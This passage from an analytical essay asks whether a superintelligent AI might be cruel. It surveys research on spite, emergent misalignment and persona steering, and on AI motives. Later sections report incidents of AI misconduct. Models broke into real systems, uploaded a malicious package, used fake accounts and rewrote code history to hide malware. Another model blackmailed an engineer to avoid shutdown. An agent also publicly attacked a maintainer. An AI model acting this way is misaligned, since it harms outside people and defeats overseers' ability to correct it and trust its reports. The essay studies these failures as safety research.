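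None of these accounts gives an indifferent AI a reason to torment anyone. Smith thinks dehumanisation works by disabling an inhibition against violence, and a paperclip maximiser has no such inhibition to disable. The perpetrators Manne describes resent people or want something from them, such as attention or obedience. She and Smith would probably disagree much more about a machine that learned its motives from people, because Smith's theory implies that propaganda could make such a machine more dangerous even if it had normal human sympathy.

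### Would cruelty wear off?

Human cruelty is usually limited because cruel people get tired, fear retaliation or punishment, and have other things to do. A superintelligence that had taken over would face hardly any of these limits, so how long its cruelty lasted would depend on whether the motive wore off.

There is little direct evidence about this. In the experiment with the bugs, students who killed more reported more pleasure, but nobody could kill more than three, and students may have killed more because they were enjoying it. Sadistic students tended to report less pleasure overall than others. This difference wasn't statistically significant, but Buckels and colleagues suggest that sadists may use cruelty to make up for feeling little pleasure otherwise. That would give them a reason to keep returning to it.

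A copy of a human motive might not include whatever limits that motive in humans. A detailed simulation of a sadist's brain would presumably get bored as the original did, though it could edit out the boredom or restart itself from an earlier state. An AI that had learned to value people's suffering, without the rest of human psychology, might never get bored.

Even if a superintelligence's cruelty weakened, its victims might not benefit. Keeping people alive would take so few resources that even a very slight wish to see them suffer could keep them in misery. For the suffering to end, the cruelty would have to disappear completely or be outweighed by something else.

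Compassion could do that. Suppose an AI's wish to hurt people starts out ten times as strong as its compassion but halves every year. If its compassion stays the same, compassion will become the stronger motive after about three years and four months, and w will become positive. If the cruelty doesn't fade, or the compassion fades too, this may never happen.

Dominance and revenge might be easier to satisfy. An AI that wanted submission would have it once nobody could resist, and one that wanted revenge would eventually run out of people who had injured it. But a human-like mind might keep finding new slights. Buckels and colleagues note that narcissists are unlikely to be aggressive unless someone threatens their ego. Even a very powerful narcissist might see threats where there were none.

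### Punishment without end

Moral punishment could last longest, because some people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer forever. The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas wrote that the blessed in heaven see the sufferings of the damned and are happier for it, because they rejoice in God's justice and their own escape, though not in the suffering itself. He defined cruelty as excess in punishment. By that definition, people who think unending punishment is just needn't regard it as cruel.

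A belief of this kind would be very dangerous in a superintelligence, or in a person who controlled one. Some sadists would rather not be sadists and might welcome a chance to change, but fanatics often regard doubt as a betrayal, so they might use an AI to protect their beliefs from criticism. They would also be hard to bargain with, since someone who thinks punishment is a duty may refuse to give it up for any reward.

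Most people are neither sadists nor psychopaths. Estimates based on Hare's checklist suggest that about 1% of adults are psychopaths. This is some reassurance about sadism, but less about punishment, which ordinary people often support. Participants in the first experiment by Rai and colleagues approved much more of executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers than of sweatshops and animal experiments. Ideology can also spread the wish to punish through a society. In a discussion published by Phi Beta Kappa (2024), Smith describes dehumanisation as a collective, ideological structure rather than a quirk of individuals.

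However, supporting the death penalty is very different from wanting endless suffering. Most people think a punishment should be proportional to the crime. If everyone had to suffer for as long as they made others suffer, a dictator who ruined a year of life for each of ten million people would face ten million years of punishment, but most people's sentences would be short. Only a belief that someone's guilt is infinite would justify endless punishment.

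Such beliefs also tend to depend on factual claims, for example about what God commands or what some group has done. If those claims were false, a superintelligence would probably find out, and it would stop punishing people if the claims were its only reason for doing so. But if it had acquired punishment as a terminal goal, better information would only change whom it considered guilty.

Only a few human motives make cruelty likely, such as enjoyment of others' suffering, a wish for revenge or for others' submission, and a belief that people deserve to suffer. A machine could share our curiosity, language and sense of humour without having any of these motives. If it resembled people more fully, it would probably also have compassion, which works against cruelty. In the second experiment by Buckels and colleagues, students with higher sadism scores tended to show less concern for others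 (r = −0.56). The most dangerous machine would want to hurt or punish people and have too little compassion to restrain it.

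## Which designs would give a machine human-like motives

There are at least four ways to build a superintelligence, and they differ in where its motives, including any desire to hurt people, would come from.

| Design | Source of its motives | Would it have compassion? | Would it be cruel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning towards a goal | Whatever scored well in training | Only if training produced it | Only if training produced it, for instance by rewarding harm |
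| Imitation of human text | The people who wrote the text | Probably some | Possibly, for the same reason |
| Brain-like system with social drives | Drives that programmers choose | If they choose well | If they include spite or make a mistake |
| Copy of a human brain | The person whose brain it was | As much as that person | As much as that person |

Today's language models combine the first two designs. Developers train a model to predict text, mostly written by people, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different behaviors and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Researchers disagree about which stage would determine a superintelligence's motives.

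### Pursuing consequences or imitating people

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, argued in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that reinforcement learning would prevail over other approaches. He expects an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to lie, cheat and steal whenever that helps it, unless somebody invents a way to prevent this.

Byrnes argues that an AI couldn't run innovative companies for years, or found new sciences, by choosing its actions at random. He thinks only two ways of choosing them work in practice. The AI might pursue consequences, which means wanting the future to turn out a certain way and searching for actions that would make it do so. Or it might imitate people, by predicting what a skilled person would do and then doing it.

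An AI that pursues consequences is ruthless by default because it considers any available means. If programmers give it the aim that a person should be happy, a powerful search will look for whatever makes that happiness most probable, which might be drugging the person by force. "It's bad to lie" similarly turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". Humans evolved social instincts that restrain this tendency, but nobody yet knows how to write the equivalent for a machine.

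An imitator isn't ruthless by default, because the people it copies mostly aren't. But Byrnes doesn't think imitation can lead to superintelligence. People invented science and industry with no examples to copy, using brains of the same basic design as in the Pleistocene. A superintelligence would also need the ability to invent without examples, and Byrnes argues that language models will never acquire it if they go on relying on imitation. Somebody will then either build a superintelligence in another way or modify language models to give them this ability, which will require making them pursue consequences. He expects a ruthless superintelligence in either case.

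Byrnes uses "sociopath" to mean something much closer to the paperclip maximiser than to AM. He predicts "callous indifference" to whether anyone lives or dies (a w of zero) rather than sadism, and he expects everyone to die. When a commenter pointed out how cruel ordinary people have been to their enemies, he heartily agreed that a non-sociopathic superintelligence might still be cruel to humans. So if he is wrong to expect ruthlessness, people might be more likely to survive but also more likely to suffer.

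Another commenter asked Byrnes how he knew there were only two methods. He replied that ordinary programming can also do impressive things, but if another approach could plausibly reach superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That reasoning is a reasonable guide to the next few years, but it only weakly supports a claim about every possible design, especially when AI systems can help invent new ones.

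### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Byrnes's claim that imitators can't get far beyond human data is the easiest part of his argument to test. In August, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note by the AI evaluation group METR, listed three problems, including the Jacobian conjecture, that people had solved with AI that year. All three came from well-known collections of open problems. In September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that 20 years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AIs broke out of containment and solved major mathematical problems. He said both had now happened. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) then reported that, within ten days in November, AI systems had helped produce a machine-checked proof of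 the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty.

Byrnes had replied to the earlier results in July, in the discussion under *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). He compared them with AlphaZero, a game-playing system that learned by reinforcement alone and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go in 72-hour training runs. A person can study for years to catch up with such knowledge, but he said mathematicians can usually understand a language model's proof quickly with concepts they already have.

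Byrnes also requires much more of a superintelligence than solving famous problems. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To pass, they would have to develop new sciences and technologies, each building on the last, as humans have done since 30,000 BC. He thinks language models can't do this because they can't keep learning indefinitely. A model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, but it can't imitate the learning that changed him. If it retrained itself on its own ideas, its mistakes would accumulate unless something tested the ideas against results. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) argues that the learning would then come from the program that kept retraining the model, not from imitation.

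The autumn results don't meet this standard. VentureBeat notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. But the results refute the simpler idea that language models can only take a small step beyond what people have already worked out, because no existing text contained the proof that mathematicians had failed to find for 167 years. Byrnes's prediction that language models will never reach superintelligence now depends on the sealed-box test, and the results have made that prediction much less reliable. An AI might also be dangerous without passing that test. In July Byrnes was confident that language models couldn't invent science and technology centuries ahead of ours, but less confident that they couldn't wipe out humanity.

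The other half of Byrnes's argument still holds, since whatever carries an AI far beyond human data will probably involve pursuing consequences. Mathematics fits this well because a computer can check proofs, so developers can automatically reward a model for each correct one without a human example. If this kind of training produced the autumn results, the ruthless superintelligence that Byrnes feared from some future design could come from a modified language model instead. He had allowed for this and said it hardly mattered which happened.

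### Whether human-like aims would survive

Many of Byrnes's critics accept that a superintelligence would choose actions for their consequences but doubt that it would be ruthless. A language model starts by imitating people, so reinforcement learning might make it better at pursuing aims it had already learned from them. Humans also choose actions for their consequences, well enough to have built a civilisation, and most of us aren't sociopaths.

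In his July essay, Byrnes estimated how much each stage contributes to a model's abilities. Suppose a model that acted at random would succeed at a task once in 10^100 attempts, imitation raises this to one in a thousand, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. We can measure each improvement by how many times it doubles the chance of success:

imitation: log₂(10^−3 ÷ 10^−100) ≈ 322 doublings

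reinforcement: log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 10 doublings.

The numbers are invented, but he thinks the proportion is about right. As further evidence, he notes that models still reason in mostly readable language. Reinforcement learning usually doesn't reward readable reasoning, so if it had transformed the models completely, their reasoning would probably look like random symbols.

The same proportion may not apply to motives, which makes it less reassuring. One commenter observed that most of what a model learns from text is facts, such as which pastry a bakery is known for. Its goals and general reasoning habits take very little information to specify but matter far more, so ten doublings could be enough to change them. Byrnes basically agreed, but thought imitation also supplies some goals. For example, a model that has learned to continue "I'm cold" with "so I'm gonna put on my coat" will get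 the coat once it can act.

Byrnes expects reinforcement learning to dilute whatever niceness a model gets from imitation, but says nobody knows how fast. He thinks it is a bad sign that a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning has already caused obvious problems. A commenter on his February essay, who worked on continual learning, thought an AI would more likely than not stay nice if developers kept training its character as it learned. The commenter argued that people interpret new experiences through the values they already have, and that this often strengthens those values.

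A toy calculation illustrates their disagreement. Suppose each round of learning replaces a tenth of whatever shapes an AI's motives. After 44 rounds, less than 1% of the original human influence remains. But if a twentieth of each round is character training, the influence of that training levels off at 5%. That would be far more than the trillionth or billionth that might be enough to keep people alive. However, 5% of the training needn't produce 5% of the motives. Byrnes thinks a ruthless AI would treat character training as one more test to pass.

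Another commenter thought that training could select against ruthlessness, as evolution did in humans. Someone who only pretended to care about their friends would probably give themselves away, and an AI's overseers can watch it far more closely than friends watch each other. Byrnes answered that keeping up two stories is easy, as people do when they discuss a television character and then the actor. He thinks lying is tiring mainly for people who aren't sociopaths. If overseers looked inside an AI and found it scheming, retraining it the same way would give the same result, and training it to pass the inspection would teach it to hide its scheming.

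Byrnes has said what would count against his view. He would "definitely" be confused if a company trained a capable model by this kind of reinforcement alone, with no imitation, and it wasn't psychopathic. He would also "probably" be confused if a model's reasoning became unreadable in any language and the model still wasn't psychopathic. Until someone runs such a test, the good behaviour of existing models is weak evidence against his view, because he already attributes that behaviour to imitation.

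A mixture could be worse than either ingredient for the people living under it. The commenter who mentioned the bakery imagined several results, including a sociopath with a few leftover human habits and an eager, human-like mind with ruthless instincts that it didn't endorse on reflection. The sociopath would probably kill people when they got in its way. The human-like mind might spare them, but it could also have kept human grudges and the skill to act on them. A machine that imitates people can pick up their faults as well as their virtues. Byrnes gives the example of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023, which had no reinforcement learning. He describes it as badly misaligned but with "a very human flavor of craziness".

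### Compassion without spite

Byrnes's own research is about a system that would learn in roughly the way the brain does. It would be a reinforcement learner, and programmers could choose what it found rewarding. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he asks whether they could give it something like the drives that make people kind. He describes four:

| | How the other person feels | How the other person feels about you |
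|---|---|---|
| Someone you see as a friend | Sympathy: their happiness is rewarding | Approval: their good opinion is rewarding |
| Someone you see as an enemy | Schadenfreude: their suffering is rewarding | Provocation: their anger at you is rewarding |

On his theory, the same brain circuits produce compassion and pleasure in an enemy's pain. In simplified form, the reward from thinking about another person is

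f × v,

where v measures how good the person feels and f is positive for friends and negative for enemies. So f works much as w does, except that it can differ from one person to another. A mind with these circuits could be devoted to most people and cruel to the rest.

The obvious remedy is to make f always positive, so that schadenfreude and provocation never arise. Byrnes thinks such an AI could still stop a bully, because sympathy for the victims would give it a reason to act and it could work out how through ordinary planning.

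But Byrnes thinks the AI might need some spite after all, at a very low level or only during training. On his theory, we sympathise with others by briefly simulating what they feel, so an AI that lacked a major human emotion might misjudge people's feelings. A different technique might make the spite unnecessary. Even a very low level isn't obviously safe in a superintelligence, at least for anyone the AI had no compassion for. The design would also depend on f keeping its sign, and a bug at OpenAI in 2019 reversed a sign in this way.

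Even if programmers got rid of spite, sympathy alone wouldn't be enough. It would make the AI want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, so it might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. It might also kill us and fill the universe with whatever matter feels the most pleasure. Byrnes hopes the approval drive would prevent this, because in humans it develops into pride, respect for other people's wishes and a sense of oneself as honest or helpful. He thinks sympathy should be able to matter without overriding the AI's other motives, but nobody knows how strong it would have to be.

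Byrnes discusses three ways the plan might fail. First, the AI might care about the wrong things. If it didn't recognise people as something to sympathise with, it would be as indifferent to them as we are to bacteria. If it sympathised too widely, it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Second, its good behaviour might depend on the risk of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines somebody finding out, but a superintelligence might know that nobody ever could. If it craved admiration, it could alter our brains so that we adored it. Third, its wish for a world full of pleasure might slowly override its respect for human norms, as it nudged the norms in that direction.

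These failures would lead to death, forced bliss or something like being a pet, but not to torment, as long as the machine had no spite. That is the main attraction of choosing individual drives instead of copying people whole, which would include their spite. Byrnes's preferred version of the machine would take pride in finding out the truth and telling people, even when they didn't want to hear it. He says of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", though he likes the alternatives less.

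### Copying a whole person

A working copy of a human brain would have human motives even if nobody understood how they worked. It would remember being a person and would presumably love the people the original loved. It would also have the original's grudges, vanity and beliefs about who deserved to suffer. The designers could refuse to scan anyone with a record of cruelty, but this would screen out sadists more reliably than people with resentments they had never had the power to act on.

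Byrnes lists several problems with relying on copies of human brains. The technology to scan a brain in enough detail may arrive only after brain-like AI. Getting a copy to run would be hard, and preventing dangerous changes in its personality over time would be harder. A copy would also have far more power than the original ever had. In Byrnes's dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist, the pessimist says that people start to behave badly when they have unchecked power over others. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But every ruler has needed other people's help, so history is a limited guide to what a copy would do once it could manage alone.

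Copying a person therefore gives the widest range of outcomes. A copy of a kind person might treat people better than any other design would, while a copy of a vengeful person would be the most likely to resemble AM.

### How training could produce spite

A machine could also become spiteful without copying anyone. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, Center on Long-Term Risk) describes four ways training might select for spite, which it takes to include vengefulness, hatred of particular groups and a general wish to frustrate others.

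The simplest is that harming others may be a good way to score well. Suppose two AIs, A and B, start with ten points each. Each can either build, which adds three points to its own score, or sabotage, which takes five from its rival. The table gives A's final score, then B's.

| | B builds | B sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | 13, 13 | 8, 10 |
| A sabotages | 10, 8 | 5, 5 |

If training rewards each AI for its own score, A should build, because building earns three more points whatever B does. If training keeps whichever AI finishes ahead, A should sabotage, because that turns a draw into a two-point win if B builds, and a two-point loss into a draw if B sabotages. B is in the same position, so both sabotage and end up with 5 points each, when they could have had 13 each by building.

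An AI that maximises its own score minus its rival's is maximising G + w·H with w equal to −1, where G is its own score and H is its rival's. Training it this way rewards what a spiteful agent would do, but it may not make the AI spiteful, because an AI that only wanted to win would make the same moves. We could tell the two apart by removing the reward for winning and checking whether the AI still gave something up to harm its rival. Even a spiteful AI might have learned to dislike only other players, but it could see people who tried to switch it off as opponents.

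Spite can also help an AI by making its threats believable. A spiteful AI loses less than others by carrying out a threat, because it gets some satisfaction from the harm. If its rivals know this, they will give in more often. Training that included many contests involving threats could therefore favour AIs known to be spiteful, even though they gained nothing by carrying out any particular threat.

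AIs might learn spite from us as well. If the people an AI imitates often retaliate when it doesn't benefit them, a desire to retaliate is a simple explanation of their behaviour, and the AI may acquire that desire. People can also seem more spiteful than they are. Macé and colleagues point out that human negotiators often overestimate how far one side's gain is the other's loss. An AI that studied their choices might conclude that they wanted the other side to lose.

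A useful habit could also go wrong in new situations. Revenge probably evolved in humans because it deters attacks, yet people often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Similarly, several AIs might learn during training to cooperate because each would punish any betrayal forever. As long as none of them betrays another, no punishment takes place, so training never corrects its harshness. The first betrayal might come after training, and humans might commit it.

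Macé and colleagues suggest scoring AIs on their own results instead of against each other, replacing contests that only one side can win, and filtering spiteful behaviour out of the examples that AIs imitate. These changes look easy to make, but they would help only if they affected the AI's final goals. If habits from early training become permanent goals, developers would have to prevent spiteful habits from forming. If early habits don't last, the final scoring rule matters more. Researchers don't know which is more accurate. Developers also want AIs that can deter attackers, and it is hard to tell a sensible punishment from a spiteful one. Macé and colleagues are not confident that their proposals would work in a misaligned AI, but they think the possibility is worth pursuing.

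### Why not a trillionth of cruelty?

Christiano thinks that an unfriendly AI might well give people a trillionth of its concern, which could be enough to keep them alive. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, replied in the online discussion of Soares's post about why an AI would kill us. He asked why the same AI couldn't have other, equally weak human-like preferences, such as enjoying its enemies' suffering or having arbitrary power over others. He added that, from a purely selfish point of view, an AI that simply killed everyone might be preferable to one with such a mixture of desires.

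Christiano agreed that an AI could easily care about people in ways they wouldn't like. He had been arguing only against the claim that it wouldn't care at all. But he thought spite was much less likely in AIs than in humans, because he couldn't see what an AI would gain from it during training. He thought an AI that learned to make threats would probably use them as a means to an end rather than develop an instinct for them.

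Wei Dai suggested two ways an AI could acquire human-like motives. Developers might train AIs against one another to make them more competitive in the real world, and spite could develop naturally during that training. Or they might try to teach an AI morality, such as a sense of fairness or justice, and it might learn to want wrongdoers to suffer.

The two-player example supports Wei Dai's first answer because it shows what an AI could gain from harming others. How much this matters depends on how often developers score AIs against each other, and on whether the AIs come to want the harm for its own sake. Christiano's reply is strongest for an AI that trains alone on tasks such as writing code, where there is nobody to harm.

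His reply also explains why training wouldn't create spite, but not why it would remove spite that an AI had already learned from human text. A trillionth of cruelty could survive training for the same reason as a trillionth of kindness, because it would do the AI almost no harm. There is still some reason to expect more kindness than cruelty, since most people are more kind than cruel and developers penalise AIs for seeming cruel. If both motives applied equally to everyone, the stronger one, probably kindness, would decide what happened.

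In Byrnes's account of human drives, people feel sympathy for friends and enjoy the suffering of enemies, so the two motives needn't cancel out. An AI with both motives might look after most of humanity and still want a few people to suffer. A trained sense of justice could have the same effect if the AI decided that the people who had tried to shut it down deserved punishment.

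## What today's language models show about human-like malice

If training on human text can make a machine vengeful or cruel, today's language models might already show signs of it. Or they might hurt people only when that helps with a task, as a paperclip maximiser would. Researchers have found behaviour of both kinds. The clearest cases of cruelty come from models that researchers deliberately trained on bad examples, while the most serious incidents involving real organisations came from models trying to finish a task.

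### Many characters in one model

A model that is learning to predict text can better predict a murderer's next line in a thriller if it has learned how murderers in thrillers think and talk. The same is true of nurses, internet trolls and computers in science fiction. Researchers use the word "persona" for a character that a model has learned this way and can act out. Developers then train the model to answer as a helpful assistant, but it can still play the other characters. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version of this idea the persona selection model and thinks it might help explain why modern training tends to produce human-like AIs.

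A toy calculation shows how further training could select the wrong persona. Suppose a model's behaviour is 999 parts helpful assistant to one part villain, and the villain is ten times as likely as the assistant to write a certain piece of harmful code. Training the model on that code multiplies the villain's odds by ten. After three such pieces the odds are

(1/999) × 10³ ≈ 1,

so the two personas are equally strong. After five, the villain is ahead by about a hundred to one. But if someone had asked for faulty code to use in a lesson, the assistant would have been just as willing to write it. The code would then be no evidence of villainy, and the odds would stay where they were.

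### Emergent misalignment

Real training is messier and takes far more examples, but an experiment by Betley and colleagues in 2025 had a similar result. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This is emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after a model trains on a narrow bad task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models, and that it didn't appear when the code was secure or when the researchers presented insecure code as educational. Since insecure code alone wasn't enough, the model seems to have learned something about the kind of character who would give a user such code without a good reason.

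*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that the effect wasn't limited to code. The researchers generated wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on any of these sets made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned.

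Wang and colleagues also trained versions of o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it contains much less information than a written example, but many of these models still became broadly misaligned. The researchers suggest that the training may have drawn on something the model had already learned. In their written reasoning, some of the models took on a "bad boy" persona or mentioned characters such as "AntiGPT".

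The researchers looked for these characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training. They then strengthened or weakened each one, a technique called "steering", and watched how the model's answers changed.

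The feature with the most control over misalignment activates strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the bad behaviour in already misaligned models.

Later work has looked for where such features come from. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models that anyone can download. Steering a single feature in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the persona structure exists before any bad training, and compares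 its effects with those of random structures of the same size. Together, these results are good evidence that training on bad code can bring out characters the model had already learned from human writing.

Another possible explanation is that bad training damages the model's ability to keep its characters apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) calls this persona-model collapse, and proposes an experiment to distinguish it from a shift towards villainous characters. Researchers would train a model on harmful examples while making it preserve the different ways its personas answered a questionnaire beforehand. If the assistant still became more villainous, collapse couldn't be the whole explanation. The answer matters because a model that mixes up its characters would be less likely than a consistent villain to pursue a cruel plan for long.

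### How much of this is cruelty?

The misalignment rates in these studies include answers that are not cruel. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or if it encouraged something illegal or unethical. The suggestion to rob a bank therefore counts, although it expresses no wish for anyone to suffer. Five of their 44 test questions were about power, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and three were about its opinions of humans.

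The personas don't all resemble sadists either. After the toxic persona, the most influential features were mostly about sarcasm, and strengthening the toxic persona itself made the model answer like a comically evil character. Models trained on insecure code were more likely than the others to mention a desire for control, which is closer to wanting dominance than to enjoying pain. Models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

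In 2025, members of Anthropic's Fellows Program identified "persona vectors", patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. According to PC Gamer's *Deliberately giving AI 'a dose of evil' may make it less evil*, suppressing the evil pattern after training made the model less evil but also less intelligent. Adding the pattern during training worked better, and the model lost little or none of its ability. Training on bad examples normally pushes a model's character towards evil, but because the added pattern already supplied the evil, the model's character didn't have to change to fit the examples.

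*Steering at the Source* (2026), which also extracts persona vectors, uses a definition of evil that fits AM. Under this definition, evil entities hate humans and "derive satisfaction from human pain", which corresponds to a negative w in the formula.

A pattern for evil shows only that a model can represent cruelty. A model would probably need something similar to write AM's speech about hatred, or to recognise a cruel message and refuse to send it. The pattern is dangerous when it controls the model's behaviour, and the steering experiments show that it can. Developers can watch for it, and Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona become more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the model gave any misaligned answers in their test. But someone with access to a model's internal workings could strengthen such a pattern on purpose.

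### An agent with a grievance

The best-known case outside the laboratory that looks like revenge occurred in February 2026, when an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun offered a minor code improvement to Matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected it. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes how the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent had researched his background before attacking his character.

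Shambaugh thought the agent had done this without human direction, but that is hard to check. 404 Media called it an "alleged AI agent" and noted that humans had often posed as AIs on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. Even if no human was involved, the motive might not have been revenge, because an agent that cared only about getting its code accepted might also publicly shame the person who rejected it to get the decision reversed. An aggrieved human programmer might write the same kind of post, and the agent's model had probably learned from many like it.

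The blog post's angry tone doesn't show that the agent acted out of spite. Anthropic says that all modern language models sometimes act as though they have emotions, and a model could act angry without feeling anything. If the agent had given up other work to keep attacking Shambaugh after he could no longer help it, that would have looked more like spite. One blog post isn't enough evidence to determine the motive, though it was an attack on Shambaugh's reputation either way.

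### Breaking into real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a hidden piece of data. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a configuration error.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. When that failed, it found a free email service, registered with the public repository that supplies most Python software and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to get into a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that this was a simulation.

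Anthropic had at first believed this explanation. In the fuller assessment, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It found no attempt to hide what they had done in these four cases, and no goal beyond the exercise.

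Nothing in this account suggests the models wanted anyone to suffer. Claude Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, whereas a sadist would have had no reason to care about authorisation.

The excuses would also be odd from a purely indifferent machine. With w = 0, the model would have no need to persuade itself that its victims aren't real, because it wouldn't matter to the model if they were. Perhaps Mythos 5 gave people some weight, but not enough to make it look honestly at the evidence. Or perhaps training had taught it to avoid admitting harm but not to avoid causing it. The second explanation has some support, because Anthropic found that the model was more willing to admit possible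 harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

A separate case from July 2026 involved more deliberate deception. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had intentionally given Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

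In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and used fake accounts to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The Record reports that after someone publicly identified the malware, the model rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence and claimed it had included the malware by accident. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm.

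Like MJ Rathbun, Mythos 5 tried to get a volunteer to approve its code, but it invented supporters instead of attacking the volunteer. Lying and covering up were useful for its task, so they are evidence of callousness rather than cruelty. The callousness was still serious. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

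### Training a better character

If models pick up bad characters from text, developers might be able to give them better ones. Researchers at Anthropic tried this after finding that, in a fictional scenario, Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one version, the model had the goal of serving American interests and learned from company emails that the engineer was having an affair.

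Its reasoning was single-minded rather than spiteful. It argued that a shutdown would end its ability to serve American interests, and that using the affair was the most effective way to prevent the shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think the model treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. It had probably learned those expectations from science fiction. In a related test, the model behaved much worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that its good behaviour was tied to the Claude character.

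The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explained its values | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of this material | About 1% |
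| A much smaller set in which the AI advised people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last set was about a twenty-eighth the size of the one above it and much less like the test, since a human faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The resulting model also did better in a broader audit, which is encouraging because it suggests the model learned something more general than how to pass one test. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19%.

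In another experiment, documents about Claude's values combined with fiction about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Many showed an AI setting healthy boundaries or coping calmly with a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether this emphasis on mental health was necessary, or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

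The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is some evidence against Byrnes's expectation that reinforcement would dilute a model's niceness. But it wasn't a hard test, because the tasks in that stage were meant to make the model harmless. A harder test would reward the model for getting results in situations where dishonesty helps. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in such training.

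Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic about character training. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic on understanding what happens inside its models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, after Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like those in the blackmail test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but the model still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had better character training.

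Anthropic has used the newer methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 still attacked real systems. Later models have improved somewhat. In a simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. It is hard to know how reassuring this is, because the newer models attacked only after stating, correctly this time, that the exercise was simulated.

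### Playing a villain and wanting people to suffer

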